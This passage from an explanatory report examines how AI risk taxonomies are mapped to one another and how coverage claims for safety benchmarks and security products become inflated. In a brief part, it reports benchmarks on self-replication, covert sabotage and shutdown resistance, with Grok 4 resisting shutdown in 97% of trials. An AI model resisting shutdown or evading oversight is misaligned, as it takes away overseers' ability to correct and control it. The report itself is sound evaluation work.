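For a share of about 70% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this gives 81 records. A small category needs fewer, because the sample covers much of it. If the category has N records, the number becomes

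n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) ÷ N)

| Records in the category | Sample for a margin of 10 points | Sample for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23 | 28 |
| 100 | 45 | 77 |
| 1,000 | 75 | 245 |
| Very many | 81 | 323 |

Reading 45 of the 100 privacy incidents would be enough to show that the split is somewhere between 60 to 40 and 80 to 20. Estimating it to within five points would take 77, so it makes more sense to read all 100 and have no sampling error.

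Recoding a whole database requires a sample from every category that the mapping splits. Popchanovska and colleagues' study used 1,200 entries from the AI Incident Database. If these were spread evenly over MIT's 24 subdomains, each would have 50, and a margin of error of 10 percentage points would require sampling 32 from each, or 768 in total (64% of the entries). For a collection of this size, it is generally better to reread every record in the categories that split, and to sample only in the few categories with hundreds of records.

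To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of leaks from 70% to 40%, an analyst needs about 40 records from each year. Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% would take about 350 from each year, more than three times as many as the example has. When the category is small and the change is modest, the analyst has to read every record.

Estimates from very small samples are less precise than they look. With ten records, the margin of error is about 28 points either way. For one category, Lambros and Wilson had only one check of the program's precision, and their estimate ranged from 3% to 78%. They rightly say this shows almost nothing about the category.

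These numbers are also reliable only if the people who reread the records always classify them correctly. A larger sample doesn't fix a vague definition, so if two people often disagree about whether a case is a leak or a guess, they should clarify the rule and code a few dozen cases again before adding more records. They also need a new sample every year for as long as anyone uses the mapping to produce counts, because the split can change, as it did between the two years of the example.

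## Turning a mapping into a claim of coverage

A coverage claim condenses a mapping into one figure, usually a percentage:

coverage = number of categories covered ÷ number of categories in the target taxonomy

To calculate coverage, somebody has to decide when a category counts as "covered" and which categories belong in the denominator. The usual standard is that a category needs at least one link. This is easy to apply, but it means a single test for leaked email addresses can cover all of MIT's privacy subdomain. Some people instead use measures such as the share of all test questions that concern a given risk. That share shows where test writers put their effort, and it can be tiny even for a risk that a few hundred good questions test well.

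### Sorting 194,955 benchmark questions

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes how companies can meet the AI Act's requirements for their most capable models. It lists capabilities and propensities that might lead to large-scale risks. A capability is something a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack, and a propensity is something it tends to do, such as invent facts. In 2025, researchers set out to measure how well public benchmarks test for these, using a list of 13 capabilities and nine propensities.

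They chose six benchmarks that large developers often cite in their public reports. The largest, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 school and professional subjects. BBQ tests for social bias, CommonsenseQA tests everyday reasoning, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. BIG-Bench Hard collects tasks that earlier models found difficult, and Humanity's Last Exam has very hard questions written by experts.

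Experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand. They compared their labels on an overlapping 20% of the sample and settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers then tried three language models on the same questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, so the researchers used it to label all 194,955 questions. A question could get several labels.

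These scores are good, but they provide little evidence about rare categories. Gemini found only 31 questions on offensive cyber capabilities in the whole set. At that rate, a sample of 597 would have only about a one in ten chance of including any, so the experts could hardly have tested whether Gemini recognises such questions.

The counts show how much a coverage figure depends on the standard:

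| Questions needed for a category to count as covered | Categories covered, out of 22 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 17 | 77% |
| At least 100 | 12 | 55% |
| At least 1,000 | 6 | 27% |
| At least 10,000 | 3 | 14% |

If one question is enough to count a risk as covered, autonomy (five questions) counts as covered just as hallucination (104,640) does. A higher threshold isn't necessarily better, because five excellent tests of autonomy would be more useful than thousands of poor ones. But five stray questions from general exams are unlikely to be excellent tests.

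Large counts can be misleading too. The researchers told Gemini to label a question with a capability or propensity if a correct answer requires it, and they treated a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. As a result, 88,648 MMLU questions count as tests for hallucination, while TruthfulQA contributes only 738, though its questions were written specifically to draw out false statements. Similarly, 9,502 questions count as tests of whether a model can process several kinds of media, but most of them are plain text that mentions something visual, such as a geometry problem that describes a diagram. The researchers point out both problems.

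### How harmful manipulation reached 88%

The Code also specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. It has no formal table linking these to the capabilities and propensities, so the researchers made one through expert discussion. They decided which capabilities and propensities could contribute to each risk and added up the labels. For harmful manipulation they included hallucination, discriminatory bias, manipulation, multiple media and misalignment, in that order:

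104,640 + 56,249 + 642 + 9,502 + 813 = 171,846

171,846 ÷ 194,955 = 88.1%

They report this as 88.2% coverage, but only 642 questions, or 0.33%, have the label for a capability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. The final text of the Code, reproduced on the website *AI Act Documents*, defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, so a model that picks the wrong answer in a history exam doesn't meet the definition.

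The link from hallucination to manipulation has some basis, since the Code's entry for hallucination also includes a tendency to produce misinformation, which can help somebody manipulate the public. The mistake is to conclude that a question tests for manipulation because it tests for hallucination and hallucination may contribute to manipulation. The same problem arises with chains of links between taxonomies.

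The total is also a sum of labels, so it counts some questions more than once. BBQ has 58,492 questions, but its labels for these five categories add up to 59,818, so at least 1,326 are duplicates. Even if the labels overlapped as much as possible, about 80% of all the questions would still have at least one of the five. Nearly all of the inflation therefore comes from counting hallucination and bias as manipulation.

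The other three risks have low coverage, but their figures are inflated in the same way:

| Systemic risk | Labels counted | Reported coverage | Largest part of the count | Most direct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | Hallucination, 104,640 | Manipulation, persuasion or deception, 642 |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | Harmful use of capabilities, 1,857 | CBRN capabilities, 17 |
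| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | Lawlessness, 1,353 | Offensive cyber capabilities, 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | Misalignment, 813 | Evading human oversight, 0 |

More than half of the CBRN figure comes from questions labelled as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and nearly all of those are from Humanity's Last Exam. The benchmark's 2,500 questions include a puzzle based on the game Sokoban. Gemini gave 1,852 of them that label, 1,852 the label for hallucination and 1,855 the label for unreliability. It probably gave all three labels to much the same questions, perhaps because they were hard. The researchers praise the benchmark as the only one to test meaningfully for harmful use, but the nearly identical counts suggest a labelling error.

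The mapping for loss of control is weakest between the questions and their label, misalignment. The Code names misalignment as a possible source of this risk, so the researchers had good reason to include it. But most of the 813 questions come from moral philosophy exams in MMLU, and a model can know what Kant wrote without acting on it. The Code also names deception as a source, but the researchers left it out. Adding the 642 deception labels would raise the figure for loss of control from 0.43% to 0.76%. An expert's decision about one link can therefore nearly double a coverage figure without any change to the tests.

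### Which of the findings hold up

More than half of the questions in the denominator probably shouldn't be there. The researchers count 115,700 questions in MMLU, but TIB's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) dataset* gives its size as 15,908. TensorFlow's catalogue page for the same benchmark, *hendrycks_test*, lists 99,842 examples in an "auxiliary" training set. Subtracting these from 115,700 leaves 15,858, only 50 fewer than TIB's figure, so the researchers seem to have included training examples that aren't part of the test.

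Without MMLU's practice questions, the six benchmarks have 95,113 questions, and BBQ makes up 61% of them instead of 30%. The share for manipulation would rise from 0.33% to between 0.42% and 0.67%, depending on how many of MMLU's 245 manipulation questions were for practice. Removing the practice questions doesn't change how well the benchmarks test for manipulation, which is a good reason not to use a share of questions as a measure of coverage.

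The researchers also calculate each category's share within each benchmark and then average the six results, so that MMLU's size doesn't dominate the average. Hallucination then averages 61.6%, unreliability 31.2% and discriminatory bias 17.2%. These three alone add up to 110% because a question can have several labels, so they shouldn't be read as parts of a whole. Bias ranks second by number of questions but third by average share, since 96% of the bias questions come from BBQ.

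The researchers used a list of 13 capabilities and nine propensities, probably from a draft, while the final Code has 14 and ten. The final version adds a capability to cause serious and lasting infringements of fundamental rights, and separates misalignment with human values from misalignment with human intent. The Code also describes its lists as non-exhaustive and adds 13 other sources of risk, such as the number of users and the level of human oversight. No benchmark question can test how many users a model has, so even a perfect score on all 24 capabilities and propensities would not amount to coverage of the Code.

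Gemini found no questions for five categories: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automating AI research, colluding with other AI systems, and mis-coordination or conflict with them. None of the objections above changes this finding, because neither removing practice questions nor averaging differently can fill an empty category. The hand-labelled sample is too small to prove that Gemini missed nothing. Even if the experts found no question about evading oversight among their 597, the full set could plausibly contain several hundred. But the format of the benchmarks makes the zeros believable, because a multiple-choice question can't show whether a model would hide its actions from a supervisor.

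The zeros apply only to these six benchmarks, as the researchers say in their discussion of limitations. They also acknowledge that companies commission other, specialised tests, which are often confidential. Elsewhere they write that no established methods exist for detecting self-replication or automated AI research. That claim was too strong, or at least it is now. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) counts six benchmarks devoted mainly to autonomy and control, including tests of self-replication, covert sabotage and resistance to shutdown. In one of the shutdown tests, Grok 4 resisted in 97% of trials. The paper also lists several benchmarks that test for collusion between AI systems.

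That survey counts a benchmark only towards risks that are its primary subject, which is a much better standard than one link. An exam question that happens to mention autonomy would add nothing. But a benchmark can be devoted to a risk and still measure it badly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the available tests and scores them on construct validity (whether a test measures what it is supposed to), content validity (whether it samples the whole range of the subject) and external validity (whether the results hold outside the test). The review finds only weak support for loss-of-control scenarios, but it attributes this to immature tests and cautions that the risk itself may not be low. A category can therefore have tests, and even reassuring results, while the evidence remains thin.

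### Attack techniques in security products

Companies that sell security software have made coverage claims for much longer. MITRE, which publishes the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, also maintains ATT&CK, an older and better-known catalogue of attacks on computer systems in general. Both catalogues have two levels, tactics and techniques. A tactic is an attacker's goal, such as stealing data, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Of the security professionals surveyed in a 2020 study, 57% said they used ATT&CK to judge how well their security products worked.

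In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (2024), Virkud, Inam and colleagues examined Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, three products that watch computers for signs of an attack. The products rely on detection rules, which are searches for suspicious activity, such as somebody using a Windows utility to erase the system's logs. The vendor labels each rule with one or more ATT&CK techniques, and a technique counts as covered if at least one rule has its label. The researchers collected 2,251 labelled rules in October 2022 and compared them with version 11 of ATT&CK, which had 14 tactics and 191 techniques.

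| What counts as coverage | Carbon Black | Splunk | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tactic with any rule | 93% | 100% | 93% |
| A technique with any rule | 55% | 52% | 48% |
| A technique with a rule of medium or high risk | no score | 43% | 42% |
| A technique with a rule of high risk | no score | 25% | 26% |
| A technique with a rule of high severity | 46% | no score | 26% |
| A technique with a rule of high confidence | no score | 46% | no score |

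A vendor could truthfully advertise the same product as covering all 14 tactics or a quarter of the techniques. The difference between the first two rows comes entirely from granularity, since a product is more likely to address some part of a broad category than of a narrow one.

The risk score combines how likely an alert is to indicate a real attack with how much damage the attack could do. Analysts seldom have time for every alert, so they often ignore those from low-risk rules. Without the low- and medium-risk rules, the coverage of Splunk and Elastic falls by about half. This result doesn't apply to Carbon Black, which has no risk score, though people sometimes quote it as if it covered all three products. Keeping only Carbon Black's high-severity rules reduced its coverage much less, from 55% to 46%. The vendors also assign these scores themselves, so they may not mean the same thing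 by "high" or "medium".

For 53 of the 191 techniques, none of the three products had a rule. Virkud and colleagues read the descriptions of all 53 and found a likely reason for 51. For 21 techniques, known detection methods don't work well, often because they would set off too many false alarms. Another 13 involve infrastructure other than the computers the product monitors, and eight take place on somebody else's systems, as when an attacker reads a company's social media pages. Other reasons include vague detection advice and dependence on which applications a customer uses.

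A vendor could write a poor rule for many of these techniques and advertise higher coverage, but its customers would get more false alarms. A score of 100% would therefore be a bad sign. It may be fairer to leave out techniques that a product could never observe. If the 13 and the eight don't overlap, removing them leaves 170 techniques, and Carbon Black's coverage rises from 55% to 62% with no new rules. This is legitimate as long as the vendor says which techniques it left out and why, because otherwise it could raise its score by declaring every difficult technique out of scope.

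Coverage figures are comparable only if vendors label their rules in the same way. To check whether they do, the researchers searched the rule descriptions for named threats, such as a piece of malware or a group of attackers, and found 37 that appeared in at least two products. For 19 of them, no two products shared a technique. The labels matched completely for only one. Splunk labelled its rules for the criminal group FIN7 with nine techniques, Elastic used three and Carbon Black used two, with no overlap.

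Some of this is expected, because a group of attackers does many things and two vendors may have written rules for different ones. But the researchers also found nearly identical rules with different labels. Elastic and Splunk both have a rule that looks for unusual uses of nslookup, a standard tool for looking up internet addresses. Elastic's label places the activity under "command and control", meaning the attacker is giving instructions to a computer, while Splunk's places it under "exfiltration", meaning theft of data. Both labels are reasonable, since attackers use the tool for either purpose.

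This does little harm when an experienced analyst reads the label on an alert, and one MITRE staff member told the researchers that such diversity could even be a good thing. But it distorts comparisons of coverage. Judging by these two rules alone, each product appears to cover a technique that the other lacks. A consultant might advise a client to buy both, which would raise the client's coverage on paper even though the two rules detect almost the same activity.

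MITRE warns users not to treat ATT&CK as a bingo card, because attackers can carry out one technique in many ways and detecting one of them isn't enough. The warning hasn't had much effect on marketing. The researchers found 19 vendors that used ATT&CK in advertisements. A company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that its customers often took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure". Customers are likely to make the same mistake when vendors advertise coverage of ATLAS or an OWASP list.

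### Eticas's alignment table

Galdon Clavell and colleagues summarise their mappings in a table with eight rows for Eticas's public categories and 18 columns for other frameworks. A cell has a C if at least one subcategory has a close or exact match in that framework, an R if the best match is broader, narrower or merely related, and a dash if there is no match. Of the 144 cells, 73 have a C, nine have an R and 62 have a dash.

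So each cell shows the best link in its category, and the reader can't tell whether one subcategory matches or all of them do. The privacy row has 12 Cs. One subcategory, the leak of personal data, has close or exact matches in six of the 12 frameworks marked C, so it alone would be enough for half of the Cs even if no other privacy risk had a match.

The row for agentic AI shows how much this can hide. In their text, Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that older frameworks largely miss the risks of AI agents, and that only frameworks published in 2025 or later cover them directly. This is plausible and would be useful to regulators. But their table gives AIR 2024 a C, the same mark as OWASP's list of risks for agents, presumably because at least one agentic subcategory closely matches one of AIR's 314 types. A reader who relied on the letters alone would conclude that a catalogue drawn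 from laws and policies of 2024 or earlier covers agents as well as a list devoted to them.

The table is a reasonable index, since an auditor can use it to see which frameworks are worth opening. It would be more informative if each cell gave a fraction, such as "3 of 7 subcategories". The dashes are probably its most useful part, because they show that 14 of the 18 frameworks have nothing that matches Eticas's environmental category.

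The statement that one mapped risk, the leak of personal data, provides evidence for seven regimes "at the conceptual level" is also a coverage claim. The seven links vary in strength. Four are exact matches (to AIUC-1, MIT, AIR 2024 and IBM), two are close matches (to NIST AI 600-1 and a W3C privacy vocabulary), and the link to the EU's AI Act is a narrow match.

The claim also depends on the version of the taxonomy. Eticas ran the test under version 2.0.0, when the category covered only personal data. Version 3.0.0 renames it "sensitive information leakage" and adds confidential and proprietary information. IBM's "revealing personal information in output" may have been an exact match for the old category, but it is narrower than the new one. Any other link whose target covers only personal data has the same problem. Unless someone reviews these links each time either taxonomy changes, the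 coverage claim will describe a category that no longer exists.

Even a correct link shows only that a test is relevant to a regime. In Eticas's example, GPT-4-0314 got an E, the worst grade, for revealing email addresses, and that result counts towards coverage as much as an A would. A company could test for every risk in all seven frameworks, fail every test and still claim full coverage.

### A completeness check with a named gap

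The alignment table starts from Eticas's own categories, so, as Galdon Clavell and colleagues explain, a category that Eticas lacks would never appear as a row. They therefore also took the 12 risk areas of NIST AI 600-1 and looked for each one in their own taxonomy. Seven had direct coverage, four had partial coverage, and one, intellectual property, was a gap.

They give several reasons for choosing NIST's list. It is short and finite, so they could check every entry. It is organised by type of risk, as theirs is, so the two are directly comparable. It is recent, authoritative and written for generative AI. Eticas also had no hand in writing it, so a good result would not be self-serving. That last reason is important because Eticas sells audits and has a commercial interest in appearing comprehensive, which the paper discloses.

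The treatment of intellectual property is the best part. Eticas tests for leaks of confidential and proprietary information, and under the rule of at least one link, it could have linked that category to NIST's intellectual property area and called the area covered. But Galdon Clavell and colleagues judge that an audit of a system can't settle questions of copyright or patents. They prefer "named gaps over weak matches", because a user who knows about a gap can find another framework to fill it, while a weak match would fail when examined.

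The three-way result can't easily be turned into one percentage, which is probably a good thing. Counting only direct coverage gives 7 ÷ 12 = 58%, and counting partial coverage as full gives 11 ÷ 12 = 92%. Counting each partial area as half gives 75%, but nobody knows whether those areas are half covered. The three counts and the name of the gap are more informative than any of these percentages and take only one more line.

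The company that wrote the taxonomy also judged what counts as direct, and an outside reviewer might move some areas to "partial". NIST's list covers only generative AI, so passing the check doesn't show that Eticas covers the risks of, say, a credit-scoring model.

More importantly, coverage by the taxonomy means that Eticas has a name and a definition for each risk, but not necessarily a working test. The company has run its full procedure, from test to grade, on some subcategories in two of its categories, privacy and bias. The taxonomy lists four mechanisms for sensitive information leakage. Eticas has developed tests for revealing data that a user has just entered and for repeating data memorised in training, but not yet for leaks between customers or the extraction of a system's hidden instructions. Galdon Clavell and colleagues record the two untested mechanisms as empty slots, so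 an auditor can see that they have been considered and that the work is unfinished. Other publishers of test suites would do well to copy this.

### Wording an honest claim

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 benchmarks and finds that they concentrate on risks that people already recognise and understand. It recommends that every benchmark include a limitations section that states which types of risk it covers, which it excludes and what it assumes about how people will use the system. A coverage claim needs the same information in a shorter form. It should also state the version of the target taxonomy, the standard for counting a category as covered, and who or what made the links.

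For a test suite, a suitable form of words would be:

> This suite has direct tests for A of the N categories in version V of the taxonomy, tests for part of each of another B, and no tests for the remaining C, which are named below. Coverage does not mean that a system passed the tests. A category counts as directly tested only if reviewers judged that the tests measure the risk itself and sample its main forms. Two people independently linked tests to categories and agreed on P% of the links.

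If the publisher has left categories out of N, the claim should name them and give the reason. Applied to the six benchmarks and the EU's Code, where nobody has judged the quality of the questions category by category, the claim has to be more modest:

A language model labeled questions from six public benchmarks with 22 capabilities and propensities based on the EU's Code of Practice. It assigned at least one question to 17 of them and at least 100 to 12, but none to evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automating AI research, colluding with other AI systems, or mis-coordination or conflict with them. Many of the questions it counted under hallucination are ordinary exam questions. Experts checked its labels on 597 questions, too few to test its accuracy on rare categories. Nobody checked the benchmarks for two further categories in the final Code.

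## Choosing between mapping, coding afresh and a common standard

Someone whose records are labelled under the wrong taxonomy can translate the labels through a mapping or relabel the records from scratch. The people who run a collection can reduce the problem in advance by labelling each record under several taxonomies or by persuading everyone to report incidents on the same form. Most organisations will need a combination of these.

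### Mapping the categories

Bagehorn and colleagues at IBM argue for mapping. They want companies to be able to line up their systems, tests and documents with both old and new definitions of risk, and they invite outsiders to add to IBM's open mapping files. The main attraction of mapping is that it takes little work. Someone who maps MIT's 24 subdomains to another taxonomy has to consider only 24 categories, however many records there are. Mapping also works without the records themselves, so it is an outsider's only option when a regulator publishes just the number of incidents in each category.

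Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that research, development, policy and auditing each need a differently organised taxonomy, so the field needs "multiple frameworks, not convergence on one". This is a good argument for having several taxonomies but a weaker one for relying on mappings between them, because taxonomies built for different purposes are the hardest to map.

A mapping takes little work because nobody examines the records, and for the same reason it can't split one category's records between two others. It works well for searching, but it is safe for counting only where each source category equals a target category or lies inside one.

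### Reading the records again

Coding incidents afresh bases each label on what happened, so it can recover facts that the old label left out, such as the leaked addresses in the Luda case. This is especially valuable for small categories, because three wrong labels in a category of ten change the count by up to 30%, and a person can read ten reports in an afternoon.

Coding incidents afresh by hand takes longer as the collection grows. MIT's tracker covers 1,600 incidents (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *How is AI harming us?*). They come from the AI Incident Database, which had 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to its director's talk at NIST (McGregor 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). If a coder needs 15 minutes for each incident, two independent coders would need 800 hours in total, or 20 working weeks, for MIT's 1,600. For the 54,386 incidents in RiskNet, they would need about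 27,000 hours, or roughly 13 years of full-time work.

Language models remove most of that work. In an update to the AI Incident Tracker (2025), its developer replaced a severity scale of 0 to 10 with one of 1 to 5 and rewrote the definitions. Mapping the old scores to the new scale would have meant guessing where a 4 belonged. He had a language model reclassify every incident instead. The OECD's monitor switched from older machine-learning methods to language models in November 2024. It analyses about 1,000 news events a day, and the OECD has also been using the new method to relabel older entries.

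Rereading is possible only when the text is available and contains the details needed to classify the incident. If a news story doesn't mention whether an attacker provoked a leak, a coder can't use it to apply a category that depends on that fact. Only the regulator can reread reports submitted to it in confidence. Even a company's own logs may be incomplete. Sidhu and colleagues note that the company deploying a system can't always monitor the text that users supply, and that storing it raises privacy concerns.

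### Keeping several labels on each record

The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies on the expectation that reasonable people will classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues also support having several taxonomies on one record. The database's *Taxonomy Policy* sets out principles for including a taxonomy, starting with relevance to the failures and hazards of AI systems.

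This option discards nothing. It also produces double-coded records, so an analyst can count how often each pair of labels occurs. A mapper who thinks two categories are equal can then check whether they contain the same incidents.

Coding incidents afresh under both taxonomies takes a lot of labelling. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) counts 70 criteria in CSET's taxonomy and 18 in GMF, so a person who applied both in full would have up to 88 fields to consider for each incident. This helps explain why fewer than a third of the database's incidents had CSET labels in 2024. Incidents that get labels may also differ from those that don't, for example if annotators prefer well-documented cases. A program can label the remaining incidents, but if the same program applies both taxonomies, it may make the same mistake about an incident in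 each, which would make two categories look more alike than they are.

### Agreeing on one reporting standard

Sidhu and colleagues treat definitions differently from taxonomies. They argue that governments must eventually reconcile conflicting legal definitions of an incident, because those definitions determine who has to report. The EU's AI Act allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. California allows 15 days for a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. To find out which deadline applies, a company has to compare the facts with each law. It can't rely on a mapping, even one that lists two definitions as a close match.

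Legislators can reconcile definitions by copying them. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version adopts California's definition instead, so developers can apply the same test in both states.

The OECD's framework goes further and standardises the contents of a report. Perset and colleagues, who work at the OECD, took 88 possible criteria from four sources: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's own incident monitor, its portal for product recalls and its framework for classifying AI systems. They kept ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the four and added 19 that supplied other essential details. Seven of the resulting 29 are mandatory:

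- a title
- a description
- how the AI system is related to the incident
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

They argue that countries should agree now, because aligning their systems later would be "costly and inefficient". The American experience with medical codes suggests that they are right. But the mandatory part of the form collects little information. The question about type of harm has seven options besides "other", and none of them is privacy, which appears only as an answer to an optional question about principles. The date, the country and the name of the system are also optional, so a report could meet the minimum without showing when or where anything happened. Authorities may make more questions mandatory, and the date should come first if they want to follow trends.

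The form improves on some existing labels. It lists "inclusive growth" and "environmental sustainability" as separate principles, which would have prevented Eticas's older file from wrongly equating environmental damage with inclusive growth.

Uptake of the OECD's reporting framework has been slow. The OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* lists it as active and non-binding. In 2025, JD Supra's *AI Watch* noted that it "remains to be seen" whether governments will adopt the criteria, and by late 2026 there was still no clear public sign that any had. The OECD's monitor uses some of the fields, and the OECD has been developing a way for the public to submit reports in the same format. The European Commission has published its own templates, although one of its officials co-chaired the OECD's expert group.

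Sidhu and colleagues compare these forms and find that they collect different information. The Commission asks for serial numbers and software versions and focuses on harm to users, while the OECD asks more about how people were using the system and covers groups such as children and trade unions. Companies can also interpret the same form differently. The Commission's template doesn't define an incident's "end date", so one company could give the day it fixed the system and another the day the harm stopped.

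Some of the disagreement is about purpose. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) finds that published proposals have different and sometimes conflicting policy goals. A report meant to alert an authority can be short, but one meant to explain a failure needs technical detail. Even a common standard may be adapted, and every adaptation creates a need for another mapping. For example, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes a "Common Taxonomy" for police and incident response teams that was adapted from a taxonomy called CERT.PT, which was itself adapted from an earlier one.

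A shared vocabulary requires less agreement, because organisations can use the same terms without agreeing on how to classify each case. Golpayegani and colleagues built terms for describing AI systems and their risks, then worked with a W3C community group to merge them into the group's existing privacy vocabulary.

### When a change of model breaks a series

Automated recoding makes it easy to relabel a collection, and therefore easy to change its history by accident. This has probably happened in MIT's tracker, where the share of incidents rated high risk under the EU's AI Act fell from 35% to 26%. The older page, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, also puts 426 incidents in the largest domain and gives that domain's share as 35%. The total must therefore have been about

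426 ÷ 0.35 = 1,217

About 0.35 × 1,217 = 426 incidents were high risk on the older page, and about 0.26 × 1,600 = 416 are on the current one. The number of high-risk incidents hardly changed while the collection grew by nearly 400. Either almost none of the new incidents were high risk, which is hard to believe, or the program relabelled many of the old ones. The June 2025 reclassification came too early to explain this, because the database's incident numbers had only reached 1,116 by then. Neither the older page nor the current one from the MIT AI Risk Repository includes an explanation.

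The EU risk level also seems to depend most on the choice of model. In its June 2026 pilot, the MIT AI Risk Repository compared eight language models with the consensus of two experts on ten incidents. Four of the eight agreed with the experts on the EU risk level less than chance would predict. The researchers then asked one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to study the errors and suggest clearer instructions. With five clarifications added, Opus 4.6 agreed with the consensus on all five taxonomies at least as well as the two experts had agreed with each other.

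So a new model or a few new sentences in the instructions can change many labels. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the researchers tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents that had prompted them. They recognise this and plan to hold back some incidents for later checks. The human standard was also modest, with a weighted kappa of 0.56 for the EU risk level and 0.31 for severity. (The weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones.)

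Labels can change even when the model and the instructions stay the same. The researchers ran each model three times on every incident. Opus 4.6 gave consistent answers 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. If 6% of labels differ between one run and the next, 96 of the tracker's 1,600 incidents would change category. Most of these changes would cancel out in a large category, but they could easily distort a category with a dozen incidents.

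The MIT team plans to reclassify the whole database with a new model and revised instructions. This is better than using the new model only for new incidents, which would create a break in the data at the changeover. The team should also keep the old labels and publish a table comparing them with the new ones. The table would give a comparability ratio for every category without further reading, and people who have quoted the old figures could see what changed.

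The same caution applies to the OECD's monitor. Its entries about chatbots and self-harm rose almost tenfold between 2024 and 2025, but the monitor switched to language models near the end of 2024. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold, so the change of method is unlikely to explain all the growth. It could explain some, unless the OECD had already relabelled its 2024 entries when the researchers counted them.

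### Keeping a mapping up to date

A mapping can become wrong without anyone editing it, because the publisher of either taxonomy can change what a category means. The rows look the same, and programs still accept them.

When Eticas extended its category for leaks of personal data to cover other confidential information, it kept the old identifier as a redirect to the new category. This helps anyone following an old citation, but a program that uses an old exact match will now reach a broader category without warning. If the program counts incidents, leaked trade secrets will look like a rise in leaks of personal data. Eticas has already retired 25 subcategories, and it deals with such changes in its own audits by recording which version of the taxonomy each one used.

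IBM's entry for hallucination links to "LLM09: Overreliance" in version 1.1 of OWASP's list for language model applications. In the next edition, from 2025, LLM09 is "Misinformation". IBM named the version, so a reader can see that the link needs checking. If IBM had written only "LLM09", a program would have moved the link from overreliance to misinformation without warning. Misinformation happens to suit hallucination better than overreliance does, but the next reused number may point to a less suitable risk.

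The MIT repository had 23 subdomains at its release in 2024, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, and now has 24. A mapping into the original version has no row for the added subdomain, so a program using that mapping would leave the subdomain empty, and a reader could conclude that no such incidents occur. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists four versions in 16 months. The same page gives the repository's size as over 1,700 risks in one place and over 1,600 in another, so "the MIT repository" does not identify a mapping's target precisely enough.

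Laws also change. Golpayegani and colleagues had to develop their vocabulary while the AI Act went through seven versions between 2021 and 2024, and further amendments took effect in July 2026.

Freezing a taxonomy would avoid these problems, but the taxonomy would go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a list of AI technologies from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Taxonomies therefore have to be revised, and somebody has to keep the mappings current. Galdon Clavell and colleagues review their mappings by hand, describe them as tentative, and are considering partial automation. If each of the 18 frameworks were revised just once a year, they would have to do a review about every three weeks. A program could reduce the work by comparing the old and new definitions and listing the rows that involve a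 changed category. A person would still have to look for new categories, because no existing rows refer to them.

### Which option suits which purpose

| Purpose | Best option | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Finding related incidents or documents | Map the categories | Show the relation, so that readers know how close a match is |
| Counting incidents in large categories | Have a program reread the records | Use one model for all years and check a random sample by hand |
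| Counting incidents in small categories | Have two people read every record | Report how often they agreed before discussion |
| Following a trend across a change of taxonomy | Keep both labels on the same records for a period | Repeat the comparison, because the split can change |
| Using old data when only labels or totals survive | Map to broader categories | Give a range wherever one category splits |
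| Studying which causes lead to which harms | Keep a cause label and a harm label side by side | Don't infer one label from the other |
| Reusing a test for another standard | Map the categories, then compare the test with the standard's text | State which parts of the target the test omits |
| Deciding whether to report an incident to an authority | Apply each law to the facts | Use a mapping only to flag cases for review |
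| Setting up a new reporting system | Start from a common form such as the OECD's | Require the date and the name of the system |

For a public collection of a few thousand incidents, cost should rarely be the deciding factor between mapping and rereading, now that a program can do the first pass. Access to the text and the number of records in the smallest important category matter more. Mapping may still be the only practical choice for a company with millions of confidential records, or for an outsider who can see only the published totals.

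### What to publish with a mapping

People who receive a mapping need enough information to judge it and to notice when it has gone out of date. A publisher should provide:

- the exact version and date of both taxonomies, with a copy of the definitions that the mappers used
- the relation for every link, the reason for it, and who or what proposed and reviewed it
- the categories for which the mappers looked for a counterpart and found none
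- how often independent mappers agreed before they discussed their differences
- the rule for records whose category has several targets
- any double-coding results, as a full table of old labels against new ones, with the number and dates of the records
- for automated recoding, the exact model, settings and instructions, the share of labels that changed on a second run, and the previous set of labels
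- the uses that the mapping supports, such as searching, and those it doesn't, such as counting
- a log of changes, the date of the next review and an address for corrections
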